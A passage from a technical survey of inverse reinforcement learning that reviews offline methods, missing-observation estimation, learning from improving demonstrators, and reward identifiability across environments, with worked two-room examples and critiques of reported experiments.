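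The online theorem, however, applies only for ε up to H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶. In the two-room world with ten-step episodes, that limit is 2.4 × 10⁻¹³, at which the formula gives on the order of 10³⁰ episodes. The offline theorem has no such condition. Comparing C* with A therefore helps show how the two problems scale, but the online bound does not indicate how much exploration a real learner needs.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs about H²SC*·min(S,A)/ε² episodes offline and H³SA·min(S,A)/ε² online. If the learner must cover all value functions, so that log N is about S, the upper bounds match these lower bounds except for powers of H, provided there are at least as many actions as states. Most problems have far more states than actions, which widens the gap.

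The "pessimism" in RLP is a deduction from the estimated reward of each state and action, which grows as the number of samples shrinks. It keeps the estimate from exceeding the reward the exact formula would give, so the estimate doesn't lead a planner toward states and actions the dataset hardly covers. Zhao and colleagues show that without this property a small reward error wouldn't guarantee a good policy. The deduction is sensible for planning, but it makes the reward misleading to read, because an untried action gets a low reward regardless of how the expert values it. PIRLO instead applies pessimism to the boundary of its set of rewards, so it doesn't alter any individual reward.

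### A learned world model with a penalty

IRLO, PIRLO and RLP all need a table of states and actions. For robots with continuous states, *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces Offline ML-IRL, which combines maximum-likelihood IRL with a learned model of the dynamics. The method first trains the model on a set of transitions, which can come from other policies. It then alternates between improving a policy inside the model and adjusting the reward to make the expert's recorded actions more likely. It computes the policy term of the gradient from rollouts in the model, so it needs no new data.

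A policy trained in a learned model can exploit the model's errors. To discourage this, the policy maximises r(s,a) + U(s,a) plus entropy, where U is a penalty that becomes more negative as the model's uncertainty increases. In practice, the learner trains several models and bases U on measures such as how much their predictions differ.

The penalty can make the recovered reward understate the expert's preference for one action over another. Suppose the expert chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and both lead to equally good states. Maximizing the likelihood requires r + U to differ by 2.2 between them. If the model is less certain about the rarer action, so that U is −1 there and 0 for the other, the learned rewards need to differ by only 1.2. An agent given this reward without the penalty would choose the preferred action 77% of the time, rather than the expert's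 90%. The expert presumably knew the environment, so the model's uncertainty was not its reason for avoiding the rarer action. RLP makes the opposite error and rates rarely seen actions too low.

Zeng and colleagues prove that the transition data only have to cover the states and actions the expert visits. With enough samples of each, the log-likelihood of the learned reward is within ε of the best achievable. They describe this as a guarantee of recovering the optimal reward, but "optimal" means most likely given the learned model and the penalty. The model can be wrong about states and actions the expert doesn't visit, and the best reward under a wrong model may compensate for its errors. The number of samples required grows with the square of C_v, a bound on the value function that is proportional to 1/(1 − γ). The theorem contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ)², so the requirement grows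 like 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is a factor of 100 million at γ = 0.99.

They tested the method on MuJoCo robots and on D4RL, a public collection of offline reinforcement learning datasets. They report that it beat earlier offline IRL and imitation methods by a large margin, especially when demonstrations were few. Returns on these tasks measure imitation. In a more informative test of the reward, they learned it from one dataset and reused it with another. This checks that the reward isn't an artefact of a single dataset's coverage, but the robot's dynamics stay the same, so a reward with the wrong shaping could still pass.

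CLARE, published by Yue and colleagues in 2023, is another conservative method with a learned dynamics model. It builds the caution into the learned reward instead of adding a penalty to the policy's objective.

### Doing without a policy

*BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) removes both the world model and the policy. It builds on conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline algorithm that fits a Q-function to a reward while lowering the Q-values of actions in general and raising those of actions in the dataset. BiCQL-ML alternates between updating Q by CQL under the current reward and fitting the reward to Q(s,a) − γV(s') on the expert's transitions. IQ-Learn uses the same inverse Bellman formula.

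Park derives this from maximum likelihood, but notes that the likelihood has no gradient with respect to the reward while Q stays fixed, which is why a regression replaces it. The likelihood in fact enters through the other step. CQL's extra term, with soft values, is

α E[V(s) − Q(s,a)] = −α E[log π(a|s)]

where α sets its strength and the average is over the dataset. Minimising this is behaviour cloning. If the reward regression is exact on those transitions, the Bellman error is zero for whatever Q the learner currently has, and cloning is the only thing left to move Q. BiCQL-ML then amounts to IQ-Learn without the penalty that selects a reward. And since the algorithm computes the CQL term on the whole dataset, Q will imitate a mixture of policies if the dataset contains one.

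Park proves that the procedure converges to a unique reward, assuming that each round brings any two candidate rewards closer together. This assumption can't hold if the networks are flexible enough. Adding a shaping term c(s) − γc(s') to the reward and c(s) to the Q-function leaves the Bellman error and the CQL term unchanged, and the regression returns the old reward plus the same shaping term. Two runs whose initial rewards differ by a shaping term can therefore keep exactly that difference from round to round.

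The experiments used four MuJoCo robots with either one or ten expert trajectories. To score a learned reward, Park froze it, trained a new policy on it with soft actor-critic in the simulator and measured the true return. This is a better test than scoring a policy trained alongside the reward, because only the reward carries over. With one trajectory, BiCQL-ML's reward led to higher returns than behaviour cloning, discriminator-actor-critic and ValueDICE on three of the four robots, while ValueDICE was slightly ahead on HalfCheetah. With ten trajectories, ValueDICE came close on several tasks. But the new policy trained in the same environment and dynamics, so the returns still measure imitation. The comparison also leaves out Offline ML-IRL.

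### Fixing the reward of one action

Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, generalise the econometricians' convention of fixing the reward of one action, the "anchor", in every state. They require

Σₐ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s)

where μ is a reference policy and g a function, both chosen in advance. Putting all of μ on one action gives the anchor assumption. Spreading it evenly and setting g to zero makes the rewards in each state sum to zero.

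Their method, GenPQR, first estimates log π(a|s), which any classifier that outputs probabilities can do. It then solves

Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γE[Q(s',a')], with a' drawn from μ

by repeated regression, each time using the previous round's Q on the right-hand side. The reward is Q(s,a), minus the average of Q over μ in that state, plus g(s). The equation is linear because μ is fixed, so the learner never has to search for an optimal policy.

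In the two-room world with staying as the anchor, Q(A, stay) = −2.303 + 0.9 Q(A, stay), so Q(A, stay) = −23.03. The same calculation gives Q(B, stay) = −1.05. Then Q(A, move) = −0.105 + 0.9 × (−1.05) = −1.05, and the reward for moving out of A is −1.05 + 23.03 = 21.97. This matches the "staying pays exactly 0" row of the original table.

The calculation assumes that a step spent staying in B is worth the same as a step spent staying in A. If the expert likes being in B, that assumption is false, and the method instead attributes the expert's behaviour to a reward of 22 for entering B and −22 for leaving it. A normalisation is safe when the anchor has the same known payoff in every state, as "do nothing" might for a firm that can measure its costs.

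Van der Laan and colleagues prove that none of this affects the comparison of two policies under the original dynamics and discount factor. Even using log π(a|s) as the reward gives the correct difference in value.

The error bound again depends on coverage, through the largest value of μ(a|s)/π(a|s). If the expert takes the anchor action 10% of the time, this ratio is 10, and the error can grow with the square root of the ratio. The method fails if the expert never takes some action, because the log of a zero probability is minus infinity.

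GenPQR was compared with DeepPQR, a neural-network method from 2020 that also uses an anchor, in a simulation with known rewards. Both methods used the same estimated policy. The scores measure the recovered reward itself, unlike most scores earlier in this section.

| Trajectories | Share of anchor actions | DeepPQR, squared error | GenPQR, squared error | DeepPQR, correlation | GenPQR, correlation |
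|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

GenPQR's advantage is largest when anchor actions are scarce, because DeepPQR learns its value function only from transitions where the agent took the anchor action. With 40 possible actions, DeepPQR's squared error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. But the simulation sets the anchor's true reward to zero, so the normalisation assumption holds by construction. The table shows how well the methods estimate the reward when that assumption is correct, and even then the correlation with the true reward is at most 0.73.

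A further experiment replaces the assumption with data from a second sample, which records states and realised payoffs but no actions for agents following the same policy. This sample gives the average reward in each state, which is a valid g with μ = π. With 20 actions and 5,000 trajectories in the second sample, the squared error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with the anchor. With only 100 trajectories, the two errors were about equal. Where such payoff records exist, they seem a much better basis for a normalisation than convention.

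Kang and colleagues (2025) also rely on an anchor action, but they use empirical risk minimisation to fit the Q-function in one step. They minimise the sum of the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices and the Bellman error for the anchor action, so they don't need to estimate transition probabilities.

### Information the expert had and the dataset lacks

The methods so far assume that the dataset records everything the expert acted on. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where it doesn't. Doctors always give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B to the rest. If the dataset omits blood pressure, the doctors appear to choose at random, picking B three times out of four. Maximum-entropy learning would then estimate that B is better by log 3, or about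 1.1, which implies that doctors often make mistakes. More records would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. In the patrolling robot example, the missed steps could be identified, but here the data don't show that anything is missing.

Benac and colleagues estimate how much information might be missing, without trying to reconstruct it. They assume the experts act almost optimally and ask how much the reward would have to vary between episodes for that to be true. Their method, MP-IRL, first fits an ordinary reward to the recorded observations and freezes it. It then gives each episode its own set of adjustments z, each of which raises or lowers the reward of one action in one region of the state space. A penalty keeps the adjustments few and small. The estimate is the average total size of z.

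The table shows how often the reward model predicts the expert's action, before and after the adjustments. In the navigation tasks, the figures cover only the regions where the hidden information matters.

| Task and recorded information | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Size of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden choice | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, one hidden choice used twice | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
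| Navigation, two hidden choices | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer simulator, one weak feature hidden | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator, time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weak features | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The size of z closely tracks the amount of hidden information. It roughly doubles when the navigation task has two independent secrets instead of one. It barely changes when real intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure gain features that don't help to predict treatment.

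MP-IRL's accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because the method fits z to each episode's own actions. In the cancer simulator, it can adjust 20 numbers per episode to fit 30 yes-or-no decisions. Benac and colleagues compare MP-IRL's 90% accuracy in intensive care with 50–60% for earlier methods on the same task, but z wouldn't be available for a new patient.

The measure also depends on the assumption, stated by Benac and colleagues, that the experts are nearly optimal. In intensive care, z still has a size of 5.63 with all recorded features included. Some of that may reflect bedside observations that were not recorded in the database. But if two doctors with identical information disagree about when to give fluids, MP-IRL will count their disagreement as missing information too.

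## Watching one agent follow several policies: learning demonstrators and changed dynamics

MP-IRL attributes every departure from optimal behaviour to information missing from the dataset, but some departures are mistakes by an agent that is still learning. An observer who keeps watching such an agent sees it follow a series of policies, and can use the changes between them to learn about the reward without assuming that the agent behaves optimally. An observer also sees several policies when an expert adapts to changes in its environment. The observer still has to assume that the expert behaves optimally, but the additional policies can remove the shaping ambiguity.

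Papers on this subject usually call the observed agent the learner. To avoid confusion, this section calls it the demonstrator and uses "observer" for the system that infers the reward.

### A reward from two imperfect policies

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, assume that the demonstrator learns by soft policy improvement. It works out the soft Q-function Q₁ of its current policy π₁, then switches to a policy π₂ proportional to exp(Q₁). At temperature 1, this means

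log π₂(a|s) = Q₁(s,a) − c(s)

where c(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. Q₁ also satisfies the Bellman equation for π₁:

Q₁(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Q₁(s',a') − log π₁(a'|s')], with a' drawn from π₁

Subtracting c(s) from a Q-function has the same effect as adding a shaping term to the reward. So log π₂ is the Q-function of π₁ under some shaped version of the true reward. Putting log π₂ into the Bellman equation and solving for that shaped reward gives

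r̄(s,a) = log π₂(a|s) + γE[KL(π₁‖π₂) in s']

The observer can calculate the right-hand side from the two policies and the dynamics. If the policies are identical, the KL term is zero and the formula gives log π, one of the rewards that fit an optimal expert.

Suppose a demonstrator in the two-room world gets 2.44 more per step in B than in A, but starts with a habit of staying where it is 90% of the time. This habit makes each visit to a room long, so the value of B exceeds that of A by 8.72, and the improved policy therefore chooses B 99.96% of the time. Neither policy is optimal, since an expert with this reward would choose B 90% of the time. An observer who mistook the improved policy for an expert's would estimate the preference for B at 7.85 instead of 2.20. The formula gives 0.41 for heading to B and −1.78 for heading to A, from either room. The difference is 2.20, so an agent trained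 to convergence on this reward chooses B 90% of the time.

The shaping ambiguity remains. Apart from a constant, the recovered reward is the V = 0 row of the original two-room table, so once the doors stick it predicts 0.90 instead of the correct 0.88. Watching more improvements doesn't help, because Jacq and colleagues prove that shaping leaves every soft improvement unchanged. If the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic, they can separate that reward from the shaping by regression, as AIRL does.

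They first tested the formula on a small grid, where they knew two of the demonstrator's policies exactly. The demonstrator's uniform policy scored −19.7 and its improved policy 0.72, while an agent trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the maximum. In a harder test, the observer had to estimate the policies from only 1,000 state-action pairs seen after each update. The observer always assumed that the demonstrators learned by soft policy iteration, but they used four different learning rules.

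| Demonstrator's learning rule | Updates observed | Demonstrator's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy iteration | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the optimum | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than the demonstrator in three cases and slightly worse with Q-learning, where the difference is well within the spread between runs. The observer assumed a temperature of 0.7 when the true value was 0.3. The formula scales with the temperature, so this made the rewards about 2.3 times too large, which may partly explain why even the first row falls short of 5.68.

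In the experiments on simulated robots, the demonstrator learned with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm. Jacq and colleagues scaled the scores so that the demonstrator's first observed policy scored 0 and its last scored 1. Agents trained on the recovered rewards scored 1.54 on Reacher, 1.53 on Ant and 1.40 on HalfCheetah, but −0.99 on Hopper. Early in training, Hopper often falls and stays down, and Jacq and colleagues suspect that the observer mistook lying on the ground for a goal.

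It isn't clear how much of the gain on the other three robots comes from watching the demonstrator improve. The observer's reward starts as the log-probability of the demonstrator's last policy, and its own policy starts as a copy of that policy. Training on the starting reward alone would make the observer favour the demonstrator's most likely actions and explore less at random, which could raise the score by itself. Jacq and colleagues don't report results for an observer trained only on the starting reward.

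### When the demonstrator learns by another rule

Most learning algorithms take much smaller steps than soft policy improvement. Suppose the demonstrator in the two rooms starts with a random policy and takes one small step that raises its probability of choosing B from 0.50 to 0.63. The KL term is the same in both rooms, so the formula returns log π₂ plus a constant. An agent trained on this reward chooses B 63% of the time. The observer has mistaken a partly trained policy for the demonstrator's goal, and makes the same mistake after each later small step.

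Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that the demonstrator follows the gradient of its expected return. They cite some evidence that human learning resembles this. The reward is linear in known features, with weights ω, and ψ(θ) is the vector of discounted features that a policy with parameters θ accumulates. The expected return is then ω·ψ(θ), and each update is

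θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + αₜ ∇ψ(θₜ) ω

where αₜ is the learning rate. This is linear in ω, so the observer can find the weights by ordinary least squares on the observed changes in θ.

The small step above fits this model. If the demonstrator chooses B with log-odds θ in both rooms, its discounted time in B is 9 times the probability of choosing B, so ∇ψ is 2.25 at θ = 0. The step raised θ by 0.549, so with a known learning rate of 0.1 the weight must be 0.549/(0.1 × 2.25) = 2.44, which is correct. An observer who doesn't know the learning rate learns only the product αω, which gives just the sign of the weight when there is one feature and the relative weights when there are several. Ramponi and colleagues therefore normalise the weights before comparing them with the true ones.

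This method doesn't remove the ambiguity caused by shaping either, because shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount and so doesn't change the gradient. If the features can express a shaping term, the least-squares problem has no unique solution. Ramponi and colleagues rule out such features by assuming a full-rank matrix.

In practice, the observer has to estimate the policy parameters, gradients and learning rates from trajectories. The LOGEL algorithm does this by first cloning each policy, then alternating between fitting the learning rates and the reward weights. When the policies are known, one part of the error bound shrinks as the observer sees more learning steps, while another shrinks only with more trajectories per policy. The second part made no visible difference in the grid experiment.

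On the grid, LOGEL recovered the weights from demonstrators that used a policy gradient, Q-learning, soft policy improvement and soft value iteration. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on the policy gradient and needed more steps than LOGEL on Q-learning and soft value iteration. LOGEL probably works even when it assumes the wrong learning rule because it relies mainly on the direction of each change, and most successful learners move in a direction that raises their return.

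The comparison on simulated robots is weaker evidence about the learning rules. LOGEL found a good reward for Hopper, where the earlier method again failed. But LOGEL only had to weigh two features, the distance moved and the size of the action, while the earlier method had to learn a neural-network reward from scratch.

Vikram Krishnamurthy and George Yin's passive Langevin method, from 2021, assumes that the demonstrator runs a stochastic gradient algorithm and that the observer sees the noisy gradients it evaluates, at points the observer does not control. The observer keeps a separate point x. When a gradient arrives, the observer moves x in that direction, with a weight that is large if the gradient was evaluated near x and close to zero otherwise, and then adds random noise. Over time, x visits each location in proportion to exp(βJ), where J is the demonstrator's objective and β depends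 on the size of the noise. If x visits one location twice as often as another, J is therefore higher at the first by 0.69/β.

For a reinforcement learner, J is the expected return as a function of the policy's parameters. Rewards that differ only by shaping give the same J up to a constant, so even perfect recovery of J would not determine the reward. The weighting also wastes most of the gradients when there are many parameters. If the demonstrator's points are spread evenly over a range of 1 in each of ten parameters, and a gradient counts only when it is within 0.1 of x in all of them, the observer uses about one gradient in ten million.

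### Guarantees that assume less about learning

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study what an observer can infer without knowing the demonstrator's update rule. In one model, they assume only that the demonstrator is no-regret, meaning that its average loss relative to the best fixed policy goes to zero.

Low regret alone is too weak a condition for recovering a reward. A demonstrator that always takes action 1 has no regret if action 1 has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, but also if all actions have the same reward. No observer can tell these cases apart, so in the worst case the error in the estimated reward never shrinks. The observer can still identify good actions by assigning a reward of 1 to the demonstrator's last action and 0 to all others. When there is only one state, the total loss from following these guesses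 exceeds the demonstrator's regret by at most 1. However, this method just copies the demonstrator, and the estimated reward adds no information to the record of actions.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend this result to several states, replacing the 1 with the number of states. The extension fails when a choice is irreversible. Suppose the starting room has two exits, one to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other to a room that gives none, and there is no way back. A demonstrator that takes the good exit has no regret. But the observer must make its first guess before seeing anything, and if it follows a wrong guess, it loses 1 at every later step. Its total loss therefore grows with time and eventually exceeds the stated bound, which stays at 3.

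In their other model, the demonstrator chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βR̂), where R̂ is its current estimate of the reward. This estimate converges to the true reward. To estimate the reward, the observer counts how often the demonstrator has taken each action, takes the logs of the counts and divides by β. If the demonstrator's total estimation error grows like √T over T steps, the observer's average error falls roughly like 1/√T, with large constants when some action is rare.

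The count gives the demonstrator's early, confused choices the same weight as its later ones. If the demonstrator acts at random for 1,000 steps and then takes the better of two actions 90% of the time for 9,000, the overall frequency is 86%. At β = 1, the estimated preference is then 1.82 instead of the correct 2.20. Discarding the first half of the record would fix the estimate in this example, but to know how much to discard, the observer needs some idea of how fast the demonstrator learns.

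Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave as an open question whether an observer of this second demonstrator can also predict its best action and its final policy with vanishing average error. Their theorem already seems to give a version of both results. If every reward estimate is within e of the truth, the action that looks best is at most 2e worse than the true best, and the KL divergence between the two policies is at most 2βe. The conjectured bounds would be better mainly because they don't depend on the rarest action.

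With several states, the theorem covers Q-values and assumes that the observer knows their sum in each state. It therefore recovers the demonstrator's preferences between actions within a state, which is the same information as its final policy, but still does not recover the state-value function V.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the learning rule with a stated limit, ε, on how far each policy falls short of the optimum. They consider several imperfect demonstrators, but the policies could equally be snapshots of one agent as it learns. The observer keeps only the rewards under which every policy meets its limit. This relaxes the feasible set from the previous section to allow for suboptimal policies, and each new policy can only shrink the set.

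Kim and colleagues prove that a new policy is guaranteed to shrink the set if its ε is less than the share of time it spends on state-action pairs that no earlier policy visited, divided by the number of pairs that earlier policies did visit. If earlier policies covered 100 pairs and the new one spends 20% of its time elsewhere, ε has to be below 0.002. This is less strict than it sounds, because the rewards are non-negative and sum to one over all states and actions. Kim and colleagues also show that the set can approach that of an optimal expert even if no policy is close to optimal, provided the declared limits are nearly exact and the policies are varied enough to rule out every wrong reward.

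The method therefore depends on the limits as much as the others depend on a learning rule. Suppose two actions have rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, and the demonstrator takes the better one 90% of the time, losing an average of 0.06 in reward per step. With ε = 0.06, the feasible rewards for the better action range from 0.47 to 0.80. With ε = 0.05, the range ends at 0.75 and excludes the true value of 0.80. Limits that are too generous keep the true reward but leave a larger set of candidates.

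### The same expert under different dynamics

None of these methods determines V. An observer can do so if the expert keeps the same reward and adapts optimally to new dynamics or a new discount factor. By the formula in the first section, each policy gives an expression for the reward in terms of its own value function, and the two expressions must agree:

log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')] = log π'(a|s) + V'(s) − γ'E'[V'(s')]

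The primes on π, V, γ and E refer to the second environment. With n states and k actions, this gives nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour, so one degree of freedom always remains. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if the equations leave nothing else undetermined. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an easy way to check this: the matrix of coefficients must have rank 2n − 1.

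In the two-room world, the second environment can be the one where attempts to move fail half the time. The matrix is 4 × 4 and has rank 3, so the condition holds. Suppose the expert chooses its preferred action with probability 0.90 in the original world and 0.8805 with the sticky doors, which correspond to log-odds of 2.197 and 1.997. Let D be the value of B minus the value of A in the original world, and D' the same gap with sticky doors. Comparing the reward for staying in B with that for staying in A gives the first equation below, and comparing moving with staying in A gives the second:

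2.197 + 0.1D = 1.997 + 0.1D'

2.197 − 0.9D = 1.997 − 0.45D'

The solution is D = 2.44 and D' = 4.44. Substituting these values back shows that the reward for staying in B is 2.44 higher than for staying in A, and that the reward for moving out of A is the same as for staying there. The expert likes being in B and doesn't care about moving itself. Of the five rewards in the original table, only the one that depends on the room alone fits both worlds.

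The rank condition assumes that the observer knows the policies exactly. If the observer put the second probability at 0.89 instead of 0.8805, D would come out as 1.30, and the observer would conclude that the expert enjoys moving to B. The two worlds are too alike for a precise answer. Cao and colleagues warn about this problem and suggest checking how well conditioned the equations are. The observer also needs accurate dynamics. By a test that Rolland and colleagues give for estimated dynamics, it can confirm the rank here only if its estimate of how often the doors fail is accurate to within about 1.2 percentage points.

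A different discount factor works better in this example. With γ = 0.5 and working doors, the same expert would choose B 77% of the time, and an error of the same size in that figure would shift D by only 0.14. Rolland and colleagues show that changing only the discount factor identifies the reward if and only if a single expert would identify a reward known to depend only on the state. But an observer can rarely change an agent's discount factor or measure it independently of the reward.

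Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments is enough to identify the reward when the world includes an exogenous variable, such as the weather, whose changes depend only on its own past. Adding 5 to the reward on every rainy day doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because the agent can't affect the rain. For the same reason, the ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of that behaviour as long as the weather stays outside the agent's control.

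They therefore also give a weaker condition for transfer. If watching the expert in a third environment would not narrow down the reward any further, every reward that fits the first two environments produces optimal behaviour in the third. They tested this on a 100-cell grid with a wind that pushes the agent. The reward could not be identified with any number of experts, but after four experts under different wind distributions, a fifth did not narrow it down further, and the recovered reward led to the right policy under new winds. In a model of a firm's investment with random productivity, the matrix had rank 552, while identification requires 799. Assuming that the reward was a combination of three known accounting quantities made it fully identifiable. These results assume that the experts' policies are known exactly, so they don't show how many demonstrations an observer would need.

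### Choosing where to watch next

An observer who can choose the environments may need far fewer of them to learn the reward. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh show that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. They also propose a greedy rule for picking the environments that most reduce the volume of possible rewards.

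In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) consider a fixed list of environments that differ in their dynamics, such as a robot's workbench with different weights and surfaces. In each round, the observer picks an environment, watches a maximum-entropy expert act in it and updates its estimate of a linear reward. They measure how informative each environment is by how strongly the expert's optimal policy there would respond to a small change in the reward. The measure is a matrix because the response depends on which part of the reward changes, and it is zero in directions that are pure shaping for that environment.

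The observer adds up these matrices for the rounds so far, then picks the environment that would add the most information relative to what it already has. Suppose it has collected 100 units of information about one direction of the reward and 2 about another. Environment X would add 10 and 0.1 units, and environment Y would add 0.5 and 1. The observer picks Y, even though X would add more in total, because Y would add 50% in the second direction, while X would add at most 10% in either.

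The response matrices depend on the true reward, which the observer doesn't know, so it calculates them from its current estimate. To make sure that estimate is good enough, the algorithm starts with a warm-up that takes the environments in turn. Villin and colleagues prove that after the warm-up, the loss from acting on the learned reward instead of the true one falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, even in the worst environment on the list. The rate depends on the number of reward directions the list can reveal, not on the list's length. An environment outside the list has an extra error from reward directions that nothing on the list reveals, and more demonstrations don't reduce it.

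The theorem requires a warm-up far longer than any experiment. For a problem with 20 states, 5 actions, ten-step episodes and a temperature of 1, the formulas imply a warm-up of at least 12 million rounds, assuming one demonstration per round and a list that reveals the whole reward up to a constant. Villin and colleagues call their condition conservative and set the warm-up to a third of the budget in practice, so the guarantee doesn't cover their results.

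The experiments ran for 100 rounds on randomly generated worlds with 20 states and 5 actions, using lists of ten dynamics. The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 new dynamics, multiplied by 100. In the evenly diverse lists, every pair of dynamics differed by a similar amount, while the uneven lists included some near-duplicates and some dynamics unlike any of the others. "Environment design" is an earlier method that looks for dynamics where the current reward estimate should do worst.

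| Method | Evenly diverse list | Unevenly diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Active, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active, with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Taking the environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

On the evenly diverse lists, having several environments matters much more than choosing well among them. Choosing well matters on the uneven lists, where using each environment in turn wastes demonstrations on near-duplicate environments and does about as well as copying the expert's policy from a single environment. In both columns, a reward learned in one environment transferred worse than a copied policy, so learning a reward doesn't by itself help with new dynamics.

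In a second test, the list contained 100 random mazes with the same three goals. Without a warm-up, the active method needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100. Taking turns is a weak baseline here because 100 demonstrations allow only one visit to each maze.

The environments that are most informative under the maximum-entropy model can be those where the model describes people worst. The active method often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. A maximum-entropy expert wanders uniformly through such a maze, so the observer infers that all the cells the expert can reach are equally rewarding. A person might instead search systematically for a way through, or give up and stand still, and the observer would interpret either behaviour as a preference for certain cells.

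Villin and colleagues show that their guarantees still hold when the expert is suboptimal, with an added error proportional to the suboptimality. This matters because an expert who has just encountered new dynamics needs time to learn them. Suppose the doors in the two-room world start to stick and the expert keeps choosing its preferred action 90% of the time out of habit. An observer who assumes that the expert has already adapted would replace 1.997 with 2.197 in both equations and get D = 0. It would conclude that the expert places no value on being in B later and only enjoys heading there. To avoid this error, the observer has to wait until the behaviour settles or model how the expert adapts. The methods for learning demonstrators could supply such a model, but they would add their own assumptions about how the expert learns.
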